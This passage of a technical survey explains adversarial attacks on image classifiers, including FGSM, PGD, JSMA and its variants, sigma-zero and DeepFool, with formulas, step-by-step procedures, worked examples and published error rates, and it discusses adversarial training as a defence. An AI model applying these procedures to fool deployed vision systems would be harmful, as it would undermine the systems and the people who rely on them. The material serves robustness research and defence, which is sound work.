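Goodfellow and colleagues meant FGSM as evidence for their theory that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier suggested that adversarial examples lie in rare "pockets" that random sampling seldom finds, and many people had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

Their argument starts from a linear score w · x with n inputs whose weights have average size m. Changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn. This effect grows in proportion to n, even though no input changes by more than ε. If every weight has size 0.1 and every change has size 0.01, the score rises by about 0.8 for an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, and by about 150 for a colour photograph with 224 × 224 × 3 values. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel, and typically move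 the digit's score by about 0.03.

Deep networks are nonlinear, but their designers choose components that behave nearly linearly because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected an attack designed for linear models to work on deep networks, and it did. They also plotted the logits of one MNIST image as they moved it along the FGSM direction. The logits followed nearly straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε, which does not fit well with the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets. This near-linearity could also explain why different models make the same mistakes. When a deep network and a shallow softmax classifier both mislabelled an adversarial image, they agreed on the wrong label 84.6 per cent of the time.

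The main objection, made by Tanay and Griffin (2016) in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, is that if the weights and pixels keep the same distributions, the score w · x also grows in proportion to n, so the perturbation's share of the total stays constant. They tested this by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and training a linear SVM at each size. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7 per cent, and the one trained on the larger images was no easier to fool, despite having more than fifty times as many pixels. Fooling the SVMs on 99 per cent of the digits took an L2 change of 4.6 at the smaller size and 31 at the larger, which is a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

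Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem that has no adversarial examples. Every image has random noise in its left half, and a right half that is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear SVM learns to ignore the left half. Changing an image along the SVM's gradient turns the right half from black through grey to white, at which point a person would change the label as well. Linearity is therefore not sufficient to cause adversarial examples. Their explanation is that a class boundary can lie very close to the data, tilted along directions in which the data hardly vary.

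Their enlarged digits are a limited test, since interpolation adds pixels but hardly any information. The objection still refutes the explicit claim in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a linear model becomes vulnerable simply by having enough inputs.

Many deep networks are piecewise linear, which means that they divide the space of images into regions and behave linearly inside each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later used this property to test the linear theory, which it takes to predict that an image and its FGSM version lie in the same region. It reports that they lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the theory's basic assumption. That conclusion seems too strong, because neighbouring regions can have similar slopes, and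 FGSM only needs the signs of most derivatives to stay the same along the path. The finding does suggest that an attacker would benefit from recomputing the gradient.

### Several smaller steps

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, did this in what they call the basic iterative method. Starting from the original image x, they repeat

x_(t+1) = Clip[x_t + α sign(∇L(x_t))],

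where α is a small step size. Clip returns any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value, or outside the permitted range, to the nearest allowed value. With pixels from 0 to 255 they used α = 1 and took the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, which is 10 steps for ε = 8. This is enough to reach the edge of the permitted region with a few steps to spare.

Increasing the training cost for the true class often produces uninteresting mistakes on ImageNet, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore added a targeted version that aims for the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. They first describe the attack as increasing log p for that class, then note that this is equivalent to decreasing the training cost with that class as the label.

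"Adversarial examples in the physical world" compared the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the Inception v3 network. FGSM halved the accuracy even at ε = 2, but larger steps reduced it little further until ε passed 32, when the noise was starting to destroy the picture. For every ε below 48, the basic iterative method fooled the network more often than FGSM did, with finer changes to the image.

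Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the same procedure into a more general form:

x_(t+1) = Π[x_t + α sign(∇L(x_t))].

Π is a projection back into the permitted region, as in the attack of Biggio and colleagues. For an L-infinity limit, the projection is clipping, and for an L2 limit, it shortens the total change to length ε whenever the change is too long. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that attackers usually choose the step by the same norm as the limit, so an L2 attack uses the rescaled gradient instead of the signs. The name projected gradient descent is slightly confusing because the attack increases the training cost, which is the same as descending on the cost's negative.

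With an L-infinity limit, PGD differs from the basic iterative method only in starting from a random point in the permitted region, and it is often repeated from several such points. Random starts don't help in the four-pixel example with ε = 0.12, because the signs of the cost gradient are the same everywhere in the permitted region. Given enough steps, PGD from any start ends at the image that FGSM reaches in one step.

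In a deep network the signs do change, and different starts lead to different local maxima of the cost. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The maxima were far apart, and the changes that led to them were almost at right angles to one another, but the cost was nearly the same at all of them. They therefore conjectured that no attack limited to first derivatives will do much better than PGD, though they acknowledge that isolated higher maxima may exist. The conjecture assumes that the gradient is useful, which it may not be when the softmax is saturated. The attacker also has to choose α and the number of steps, a choice that later attacks automate.

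Taking many steps instead of one helps most against networks that resist the single step. Jung, Akhtar and Hassan (2021), in *Analysing Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning*, attacked four ImageNet networks with 1,000 images that all four had classified correctly. With ε = 8 out of 255, FGSM fooled MobileNet, a small network for phones, on 98.3 per cent of the images, but Inception v3 on only 66.3 per cent. The basic iterative method and PGD fooled every network on at least 99.8 per cent of the images.

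The following error rates are historical and come from networks without any defence:

| Attack | Dataset and network | Limit ε | Error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | MNIST, shallow softmax | 0.25 | 99.9% | Goodfellow and colleagues |
| FGSM | MNIST, maxout | 0.25 | 89.4% | Goodfellow and colleagues |
| FGSM | CIFAR-10, convolutional maxout | 0.1, rescaled pixels | 87.15% | Goodfellow and colleagues |
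| FGSM | MNIST, convolutional | 0.3 | 93.6% | Mądry and colleagues |
| FGSM | ImageNet, Inception v3 | 8/255 | 66.3% | Jung and colleagues |
| PGD, 50 steps | ImageNet, Inception v3 | 8/255 | 99.9% | Jung and colleagues |

A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, gave its wrong answers on MNIST an average probability of 97.6 per cent. The MNIST limits are large compared with the distortions of about 0.06 that the L-BFGS attack needed on other networks. FGSM takes less computation than L-BFGS but changes the image more visibly.

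### Training on the attack

A defender can use the same attacks to generate images and train the network on them with their correct labels, a defence called adversarial training. Szegedy and colleagues had already tried this on a small MNIST network, using a pool of adversarial examples that they continually replaced in part. They got the test error below 1.2 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. But old examples become less effective each time the weights change, and L-BFGS needs many backward passes to generate each new one.

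FGSM needs only one gradient computation per example, so Goodfellow and colleagues could make fresh examples at every training step. They minimised the average of the cost on the original image and the cost on its FGSM version. This reduced the error rate of a maxout network on FGSM examples from MNIST from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2 per cent for one kind of noise and 90.4 per cent for another.

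Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM images with a large ε learned to recognise the narrow set of changes that FGSM makes, and had no resistance to PGD. They also warned against testing a defence with FGSM alone. An earlier paper had reported 70 per cent accuracy against FGSM at ε = 0.7, even though an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image uniformly grey.

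They state the aim of adversarial training as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over the weights the average of [the largest L(x + r) over all permitted r].

At each training step, PGD handles the inner part by looking for the worst permitted version of each training image, and the software then handles the outer part by adjusting the weights to reduce the cost on that version. Danskin's theorem justifies treating the altered image as fixed while adjusting the weights. Its conditions don't strictly hold here, because the networks aren't differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the cost on adversarial images still fell steadily during training.

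The accuracy of their trained networks in 2017, under attack by someone who knew the weights, was as follows:

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD as in training (40 steps of 0.01; 7 steps of 2/255) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| strongest PGD (100 steps, 20 restarts; 20 steps) | 89.3% | 45.8% |

Without a defence, the MNIST network's accuracy under FGSM was 6.4 per cent. The defence was much weaker on CIFAR-10, where it also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2 to 87.3 per cent. Running PGD on a margin instead of the training cost gave 46.8 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, almost the same as the strongest PGD. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply soon after ε passed 0.3, the limit chosen for training. These figures do not reflect the performance of current networks.

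Adversarial training with seven PGD steps takes roughly eight times as long as ordinary training, because an ordinary training step takes one forward and one backward pass and each PGD step adds one more of each. Computing a full Jacobian at all seven steps would take 70 backward passes per image on CIFAR-10 and 7,000 on ImageNet, but differentiating a single margin would take only one per step, the same as differentiating the training cost.

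An attack that uses one backward pass per step can still be inefficient if each step achieves little. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) argues that training needs a strong attack that takes little compute, and finds PGD with an L1 limit too inefficient because each step changes only one pixel. The paper's replacement, as Jung and colleagues describe it, changes every pixel whose derivative ranks above a chosen percentile, then rescales the result to an L1 length of 1.

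## The Jacobian-based saliency map attack

Papernot and colleagues designed the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) for attackers who want to leave most of the image untouched. It pushes a few pixels to the end of their range. Changing only one or two pixels per step makes it inefficient for training. JSMA chooses which pixels to change using a saliency map, which scores each pixel by its influence on the network's output. Saliency maps were first used to visualise what a network responds to.

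### Scoring the pixels

The attacker chooses a target class t and a limit on the number of changed pixels, then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
2. Score each pixel by how much brightening it would raise the target's output and lower the other outputs.
3. Change the pixel with the highest score by a fixed amount θ.
4. Stop if the network assigns label t or the number of changed pixels reaches the limit.

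Write a_i for the derivative of the target's output with respect to pixel i, and b_i for the sum of the derivatives of all the other outputs. The score is

S_i = 0 if a_i < 0 or b_i > 0, and S_i = a_i |b_i| otherwise.

The two conditions exclude pixels that, if brightened, would lower the target class's output or raise the sum of the other classes' outputs. The attacker reverses both inequalities to find pixels to darken.

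In the four-pixel example with B as the target, the logits give these scores:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a_i (logit of B) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| b_i (logits of A and C together) | 5 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| score S_i | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Only pixel 2 has a positive score. Raising that pixel to 1 changes the logits to (3, 4, 0.5), so the classifier labels the image as B.

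Because the score is a product, it is positive only if a pixel both raises the target and lowers the other classes. Papernot and colleagues, however, write that a high score means a pixel does either or both. If the target is C, no pixel has a positive score. Brightening pixel 4 would raise the logit of C but leave the other two unchanged, so b_4 is 0 and the score is 0. The attacker therefore cannot use the map to choose a pixel, although an image with label C exists at an L2 distance of 0.48.

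The cost gradient can also guide a one-pixel attack, as the L1 step showed. That step darkens pixel 1, and lowering the pixel to 0 gives the logits (1, 2, 0.5), so the label is again B. The two attacks are equally good here because changing either pixel by 0.25 makes the logits of A and B equal. If the attacker replaces the true class in the cost with B, the largest entry of the gradient belongs to pixel 2, which JSMA also chooses.

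### Pairs of pixels

Few pixels in a real image meet both conditions, so Papernot and colleagues score pairs instead. They add a_i and b_i over the two pixels and apply the same rule to the sums. In their example, one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, and another has a = −0.5 and b = −6. Each fails one condition, but together they have a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, which gives a score of about 26.6. Larger groups would be more flexible, but the number of combinations grows quickly with group size.

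Searching only for pairs can also make the attack fail. In the four-pixel example with target B, every pair that contains pixel 2 has a positive b, and every other pair has a = 0, so the search finds no suitable pair, although changing pixel 2 alone would succeed.

In the main experiments θ is 1, so each step turns two pixels white. The attack then removes them from the search and never changes them back. Papernot and colleagues describe this as a best-first search without backtracking.

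### Why the layer before the softmax matters

The experiments apply this formula to the logits to avoid the softmax's extreme derivatives. Both conditions are needed because logits don't sum to a constant, so a pixel that raises the target's logit may also raise the others.

When the Jacobian is computed from the class probabilities, its entries for each pixel sum to zero, so b_i = −a_i. The two conditions are then the same, and an accepted pixel's score is a_i². A pair's score is the square of its summed target derivatives, so the best pair is the two pixels with the largest a_i.

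The gradient of the training cost with t as the label is −∇p_t / p_t, as shown earlier, so the pixels with the largest a_i are those where brightening lowers this cost fastest. The probability version of JSMA is therefore a cost-gradient attack that changes two pixels per step, and it needs only one backward pass to choose them. In the four-pixel example it picks pixels 2 and 4, and raising both to 1 gives the logits (3, 4, 1.5) and the label B.

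### Results on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues attacked a version of LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading digits, that had 99.41 per cent accuracy on the MNIST test set. They took 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets and attacked every image once for each of the nine wrong labels, making 270,000 attacks. Each attack could change at most 14.5 per cent of the pixels, which allows 56 steps and 112 changed pixels.

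The attack produced the target label 97.10 per cent of the time. Successful attacks changed 4.02 per cent of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. The success rates for the three sets were within 0.2 percentage points of one another, so training the network on an image didn't make that image harder to attack.

Darkening pixels instead of brightening them succeeded in only 64.7 per cent of 9,000 attempts. Papernot and colleagues suggest that darkening pixels leaves the network less information to extract. A simpler explanation is that most of an MNIST image is already black, so an attacker has few pixels to darken.

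Images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy to turn into other digits, while images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard. As targets, 0, 8 and 9 were easy and 1 and 7 were hard, which makes sense for an attack that can only add white. For difficult pairs of original and target digits, most of the extra changes were needed to move the image out of its original class. After that, reaching the target took about the same effort for every pair.

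Papernot and colleagues also wanted to predict this difficulty without running the attack. Their "adversarial distance" is the share of pixels whose score is zero at the first step, and its averages over pairs of classes resembled the measured difficulty. Its weakness as a measure of robustness is that it depends on JSMA's own scoring rule. In the four-pixel example, the distance to C is 1, the highest possible value, even though a different attack can reach C.

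A study with 349 participants on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, tested whether people could still read the altered digits. Participants correctly named 95.3 per cent of unaltered digits, about 90 per cent of those with up to 14.29 per cent of their pixels changed, and 71 per cent of those with more changed. When the attack changed each pixel by at most 0.7 instead of 1, accuracy was about the same as on the originals. Papernot and colleagues conclude that people cannot perceive the perturbation, but the study does not establish this. Participants had to say whether an image showed a digit and which one, so someone who noticed the white specks could still answer correctly.

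The 97 per cent success rate also depends on the network. In *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (2020), Combey, Loison and colleagues trained a LeNet to 99.98 per cent accuracy on the training images, compared with 98.93 per cent for the original network. The two networks had almost the same test accuracy, but JSMA succeeded against the new one only 87.3 per cent of the time with the same pixel limit. On another LeNet with 99.34 per cent training accuracy, the success rate was 96.7 per cent.

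### Is it more powerful than gradient descent?

The logit and probability versions of JSMA allow a fairly direct comparison of the two derivatives, because they differ only in which output they differentiate and the probability version ranks pixels by the cost gradient. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner) and the later *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (Wiyatno and Xu, 2018) tested both versions on undefended networks. The table gives the average number of changes, and "easiest" means the target that took the fewest changes for each image.

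| Source | Dataset | Target | Logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | MNIST | easiest | 20 | 17 |
| Carlini and Wagner | MNIST | random | 56 | 45 |
| Carlini and Wagner | CIFAR-10 | easiest | 20 | 25 |
| Carlini and Wagner | CIFAR-10 | random | 58 | 110 |
| Wiyatno and Xu | MNIST | easiest | 52.0 | 17.9 |
| Wiyatno and Xu | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | easiest | 45.1 | 17.5 |
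| Wiyatno and Xu | CIFAR-10 | easiest | 42.2 | 15.5 |

Neither derivative consistently requires fewer changes. Wiyatno and Xu needed far fewer changes with probabilities than with logits on all three datasets, while Carlini and Wagner found a smaller advantage for probabilities on MNIST and an advantage for logits on CIFAR-10. The logit counts for the easiest MNIST target, 20 and 52, are hard to reconcile because both papers used the same network architecture. The difference probably comes from the implementations. The probability version also fails on defensively distilled networks, whose softmax is saturated.

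The claim that forward-derivative methods are much more powerful than gradient descent is true only in a narrow sense. JSMA changes far fewer pixels than FGSM, which changes almost all of them, but FGSM was not designed to keep that number low. JSMA does badly when perturbations are measured by L2 norm. The distortions that Szegedy and colleagues reported for L-BFGS on MNIST correspond to L2 norms of about 1.6 to 1.8. Wiyatno and Xu measured averages of 3.2 for the probability version of JSMA and 5.2 for the logit version, though on different networks.

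Gradient descent can also produce adversarial examples that change fewer pixels than JSMA's. With random targets, Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack changed an average of 16 pixels on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10, compared with 45 and 58 for the better version of JSMA on each dataset. Their attack minimizes a difference between logits, so it uses output derivatives too, and the result is evidence against JSMA's way of choosing pixels rather than against differentiating the outputs. JSMA starts with an empty set of pixels and can't remove one it has added, while Carlini and Wagner's attack starts with every pixel and removes those that matter least.

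### Large images

Papernot and colleagues saw no reason why JSMA should perform poorly on larger networks. Carlini and Wagner could not run it on ImageNet, even after making an existing implementation 50 times faster. Their ImageNet network takes images with 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values, and they estimate that checking all pairs of values takes about 2^36 (69 billion) operations at each step. An MNIST image has only about 307,000 pairs.

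They write that JSMA's success "falls off dramatically" without the pair search, but they give no figures. They list both versions of JSMA as succeeding on 0 per cent of ImageNet images because they couldn't run the attack in full, so the 0 per cent isn't a measured success rate.

JSMA needs only two backward passes per step, so computing the Jacobian is not the main obstacle. An attacker can also avoid the full pair search. The probability version needs only the two largest a_i, which can be found in one pass through the list. With logits, an attacker can ignore any pixel if at least two others have both a larger a_i and a lower b_i, because swapping in one of those would raise the pair's score. This should leave far fewer pairs to check. Carlini and Wagner's 0 per cent doesn't establish whether JSMA would succeed on ImageNet with these shortcuts.

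### Maximal and weighted variants

The original attack needs a target class and a choice between brightening and darkening pixels. Wiyatno and Xu removed both requirements. Their non-targeted version lowers the output of the true class. When the outputs are probabilities, it ranks pixels by the ordinary cost gradient, for the same reason that the targeted version ranks them by the gradient of the targeted cost. Their maximal version (M-JSMA) scores every pair of pixels for every class in both directions, then makes the change with the highest score. M-JSMA uses each row of the Jacobian separately, so it needs a backward pass for every class.

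On undefended networks, the probability version of M-JSMA changed an average of 14.1 pixels on MNIST, 18.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 19.1 on CIFAR-10. The targeted attack, with the easiest target for each image, changed 17.9, 17.5 and 15.5. The extra freedom thus reduced the number of changes only on MNIST, but M-JSMA gets similar results in one run, without trying every target. When Wiyatno and Xu used smaller steps, changing pixels by 0.1 at a time and by no more than 0.5 in total, the average number of MNIST pixels M-JSMA changed rose from 14.9 to 31.5, but the average L2 size of the perturbation fell from 3.04 to 1.71.

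Another problem is that JSMA treats all classes other than the target alike. Carlini and Wagner point out that it rejects a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 if the pixel also raises the logit of the least likely class by 15, even though that class has no chance of becoming the label. A pixel can also pass both conditions while raising the current class's logit more than the target's, if it lowers the logits of several irrelevant classes enough.

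Combey and colleagues address this by weighting each of the other classes by its probability. They start from the derivative

∂ log p_t / ∂x_i = (1 − p_t) ∂z_t/∂x_i − Σ_(k≠t) p_k ∂z_k/∂x_i.

This is the targeted cost gradient with its sign reversed. Weighted JSMA keeps a_i but replaces b_i with the last sum, Σ p_k ∂z_k/∂x_i. It still multiplies the two parts, whereas the cost gradient subtracts one from the other. If a pixel meets the new conditions, a small increase in it is certain to raise the target's probability, which the original conditions don't guarantee. The Taylor version also multiplies each derivative by the distance between the pixel's current value and its maximum, because brightening an almost white pixel has little effect.

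The table compares the three attacks on test images that the networks had classified correctly, with a limit of 56 steps:

| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST changes | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.3% | 44.6 | 84.9% | 46.1 |
| Weighted | 97.0% | 38.1 | 95.0% | 38.8 |
| Taylor | 98.7% | 35.5 | 97.0% | 37.5 |

The averages include only successful attacks, which favors JSMA because it fails on more of the difficult cases. Using the weights from the cost gradient therefore improved JSMA, which most authors cite as the alternative to methods that use cost gradients.

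The variants are also faster because they need fewer steps. Attacking 1,000 MNIST images one at a time took 3,964 seconds with JSMA and 2,797 with the Taylor version. But when Combey and colleagues attacked all the images in one batch, each of the three methods took about 250 seconds. On 1,000 images of German traffic signs, a weighted version of M-JSMA succeeded 99.4 per cent of the time and changed 15.5 values on average. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack changed 13.6 on average but took about 41 times as long.

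### Sparse attacks by gradient descent

Finding the smallest number of pixels that changes the label is a hard combinatorial problem, and the count itself has no useful gradient. JSMA avoids this by choosing pixels greedily. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, instead replace the count with a smooth approximation, so that ordinary gradient descent can reduce it. For a change δ to an image with d values, their attack minimises

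M(x + δ) + (1/d) Σ_i δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ).

While the classifier's label is correct, M is the margin of the true class over the highest-scoring other class, plus 1. Once the label is wrong, M is 0, so the attack alternates between changing the label and reducing the number of changes. In the second term, σ is 0.001, so a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as only 0.09.

Each iteration takes one backward pass and then does the following:

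1. Rescale the gradient so that its largest entry has size 1.
2. Take a step against the gradient and clip the image to its permitted range.
3. Undo every change smaller than a threshold τ, which starts at 0.3.
4. Raise τ slightly if the label is wrong, and lower it if the label is still correct.

The step size shrinks over the run, and the attack returns the successful image with the fewest changes. σ-zero needs the threshold, because without it the attack changes nearly every value by a small amount. In the four-pixel example, the first step moves the image to (0, 1, 0, 0.5), which changes three pixels and gives label B. The attack uses the remaining iterations to reduce the number of changed pixels.

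The derivative of M is the difference between two rows of the logit Jacobian, so σ-zero uses output derivatives, but it never computes the full Jacobian. The table compares it with two earlier attacks. Fast Minimum Norm (FMN) is the strongest of the fast ones, and the Brendel-Bethge attack starts from an image that the network already mislabels and follows the class boundary back towards the original. The numbers are the median number of changed values after 1,000 iterations:

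| Network | σ-zero | FMN | Brendel-Bethge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 9 | 24 | 89 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 11 | 26 | 16 |
| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-18 | 5 | 12 | 7 |
| ImageNet, most resistant network in the main comparison | 23 | 58 | 31 |

On the undefended ImageNet network, σ-zero took 1.2 seconds per image and the Brendel-Bethge attack took 232 seconds. Cinà and colleagues did not test JSMA, and their counts of changed values are not directly comparable with those reported for it. Their tests accepted any wrong label, which is easier to reach than a chosen one, and counted the three colour values of each pixel separately.

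Their other comparison fixed the number of values each attack could change and included Sparse-RS, a random search that uses no derivatives. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table, with 24 values, σ-zero succeeded on 77.1 per cent of images, Sparse-RS on 72.5 per cent and an L0 version of PGD on 38.2 per cent. Choosing the values well was evidently more important than having the gradient. On the MNIST network, Sparse-RS was slightly ahead of σ-zero, with 98.9 per cent against 98.1. The gradient was more useful on large images. With 100 values on the undefended ImageNet network, σ-zero succeeded 99.7 per cent of the time and Sparse-RS 89.3 per cent.

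## DeepFool and universal perturbations

Like σ-zero, DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the label, but it measures size by L2 length instead of by the number of changed values. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) wanted a reliable way to compare how robust different networks are. They define a network's robustness at an image as the length of this smallest change. To get one number per network, they divide this length by the length of the image and average the results over a test set. An exact search takes too much computation on a large network, so DeepFool approximates the smallest change by treating the class boundaries as flat.

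### Stepping to the nearest boundary

In a linear classifier, the boundary between the current class c and a rival k is the flat surface where their logits are equal. The margin z_c − z_k falls fastest along ∇z_k − ∇z_c, the difference between two rows of the Jacobian, and it falls at a rate equal to the length of that difference. The distance to the boundary is therefore

d_k = (z_c − z_k) / ‖∇z_k − ∇z_c‖.

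DeepFool computes this distance for every rival class, picks the class l with the smallest one, and moves the image straight to that boundary:

r = (z_c − z_l) (∇z_l − ∇z_c) / ‖∇z_l − ∇z_c‖².

A deep network's decision boundaries are curved, so the step usually lands near the boundary but not on it. DeepFool then recomputes the logits and the Jacobian at the new image and steps again, until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that this usually takes fewer than three steps. A step that landed exactly on the boundary would leave the two logits equal, so they multiply the total change by 1.02 to push the image across. With two classes, the procedure is Newton's method for finding where the score equals zero.

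In the four-pixel example, the difference of rows for B is (−4, 4, −2, 0), which has length 6. The margin over B is 1, so the distance is 1/6, or about 0.167. For C, the difference is (−3, −1, −2, 2), with length 4.24, and the margin of 2 gives a distance of 0.47. DeepFool therefore moves toward B, changing the image by (−0.111, 0.111, −0.056, 0). This change reaches the boundary, where A and B are tied at 2.444. The overshoot then puts B ahead by 0.02, at a total length of 0.170. Because the classifier is linear, no change shorter than 0.167 can alter the label.

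At a distance of 0.47, A and C tie, but the label is B. An image moving in this direction gets label C only at 0.71, so stepping to the boundary of a chosen class doesn't guarantee that label. At the nearest boundary, no third class can score higher than the two that tie, because it would have a nearer boundary of its own. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists DeepFool as an untargeted attack only.

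Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also give versions for other norms. For L-infinity, the distance is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute entries of ∇z_k − ∇z_c, and each pixel moves by that distance in the direction of its corresponding entry's sign. In the example, this gives a change of (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0).

### Why DeepFool needs several rows

DeepFool uses the derivatives of the outputs and never computes the training cost. It needs each row of the Jacobian separately, because the nearest boundary may not belong to the runner-up class. For example, at the image (0.4, 0.3, 0.4, 0.65), the four-pixel classifier's logits are 2.4 for A, 1.2 for B and 1.4 for C. C is the runner-up, but its boundary is 0.24 away, while B's is 0.20 away. An attacker who chose the class with the smallest logit margin would therefore target C instead of B.

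Comparing all the boundaries takes one backward pass per class at every step, or a thousand passes on ImageNet. The original algorithm includes every class, but CleverHans, a software library of attacks, by default considers only the ten classes with the largest logits, which takes ten passes. If a class outside these ten has the nearest boundary, the attack can still succeed, but with a larger change to the image than necessary.

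The CleverHans code differentiates the logits, and this choice matters as it did for JSMA. If DeepFool used probabilities in the four-pixel example, its first step would have length 0.194 and overshoot the boundary by about 16 per cent, because probabilities don't change linearly with the pixels. The error would be far larger under saturation, where the difference between the two probabilities would be close to 1 and its gradient close to 0, so DeepFool would compute a very large distance.

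### Size and running time

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with FGSM and the L-BFGS attack on six undefended networks. The table gives the average L2 length of the change as a percentage of the image's length, with the time per image in brackets:

| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 20% (110 ms) | 100% (20 ms) | 25% (over 4 s) |
| MNIST, fully connected | 11% (50 ms) | 39% (10 ms) | 12% (over 2 s) |
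| CIFAR-10, Network in Network | 2.3% (1,100 ms) | 12% (180 ms) | 2.4% (over 50 s) |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 3.0% (220 ms) | 13% (50 ms) | 3.9% (over 7 s) |
| ImageNet, CaffeNet | 0.27% (510 ms) | 3.5% (50 ms) | not tested |
| ImageNet, GoogLeNet | 0.19% (800 ms) | 4.7% (80 ms) | not tested |

The ImageNet running times are for a graphics card, and the others are for a laptop. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues write that a change 1,000 times smaller than the image is enough to fool the ImageNet networks, but their reported averages imply a factor of roughly 370 to 530.

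The comparison is unfair to FGSM in two ways. FGSM takes the best step for an L-infinity limit, so measuring it by L2 puts it at a disadvantage. On the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, FGSM's changes were 3.5 to 5 times as large as DeepFool's by L2, but 1.9 to 3 times as large by L-infinity. DeepFool also adjusts the size of the change to each image, whereas FGSM used one ε for all images, chosen to fool 90 per cent of them, so most images received a larger change than they needed.

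Comparing DeepFool with the L-BFGS attack is a better test of the two derivatives, because both attacks look for the smallest change, but L-BFGS uses the gradient of the training cost instead of the Jacobian. The L-BFGS changes were only 4 to 30 per cent larger than DeepFool's. DeepFool's main advantage was speed, since L-BFGS took at least 30 times as long.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also trained the four smaller networks for five more epochs on adversarial images. Training on DeepFool images raised robustness by about 50 per cent on the MNIST networks. Training on FGSM images lowered robustness in some cases and raised the test error of the MNIST LeNet from 1 to 4.4 per cent. To check whether the FGSM changes were too large, the researchers doubled and tripled the DeepFool changes, and training on these images also gave less robust networks. However, they measured robustness with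 DeepFool, which may favour a network trained on DeepFool images.

### The smallest change or the most damage

In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) classify DeepFool as a minimum-norm attack, and FGSM and PGD as bounded-norm attacks. A bounded-norm attack limits the perturbation's norm to ε and tries to make the classifier err as badly as possible within that limit, usually by raising the training cost. A minimum-norm attack sets no such limit and stops once the label changes.

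The two attacks give different results even when they follow the same direction. In the two-class version of the four-pixel example, Biggio's attack with an L2 limit of 0.3 lowered the margin to −0.8. DeepFool stops when the perturbation has a length of 0.17 and the margin is −0.02, a narrow success of the kind Biggio and colleagues wanted to avoid.

A minimum-norm attack is useful for measuring robustness because it gives a distance for every image. If five correctly classified images have distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, the network's accuracy under attack is 60 per cent at a limit of 0.3 and 20 per cent at 0.5. A tester can calculate the accuracy at any other limit from the same distances, whereas PGD needs a new run for each limit. The distances are only upper bounds, though, because a better attack might find smaller changes. A weak attack therefore overstates the network's accuracy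 across the range of limits.

A ranking based on a single limit can also be misleading. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that when they changed ε from its usual value, 17 defences on CIFAR-10 moved at least five places under L2, and all ten networks they ranked on ImageNet under L-infinity moved at least two.

The attacker's goal doesn't determine which derivative to use, and the attacks covered so far include every combination:

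| Goal | Training cost | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| smallest change | L-BFGS | DeepFool |
| most damage within a limit | FGSM, PGD | Biggio's attack |

Comparing DeepFool with FGSM changes both the goal and the derivative, so DeepFool's smaller perturbations don't show that output derivatives are better.

### One pattern for many images

DeepFool computes a new change for every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single pattern v that changes the label of most images when an attacker adds it to them. They limit the size of v to ξ and measure success by the fooling rate, the share of images whose label changes. Their algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of sample images:

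1. Add v to the next image. If the label has already changed, skip the image.
2. Otherwise, run DeepFool from the altered image to find the smallest extra change that alters the label.
3. Add this change to v, and project v back to the permitted size if it is too large.
4. Keep going through the set until the fooling rate reaches the chosen target.

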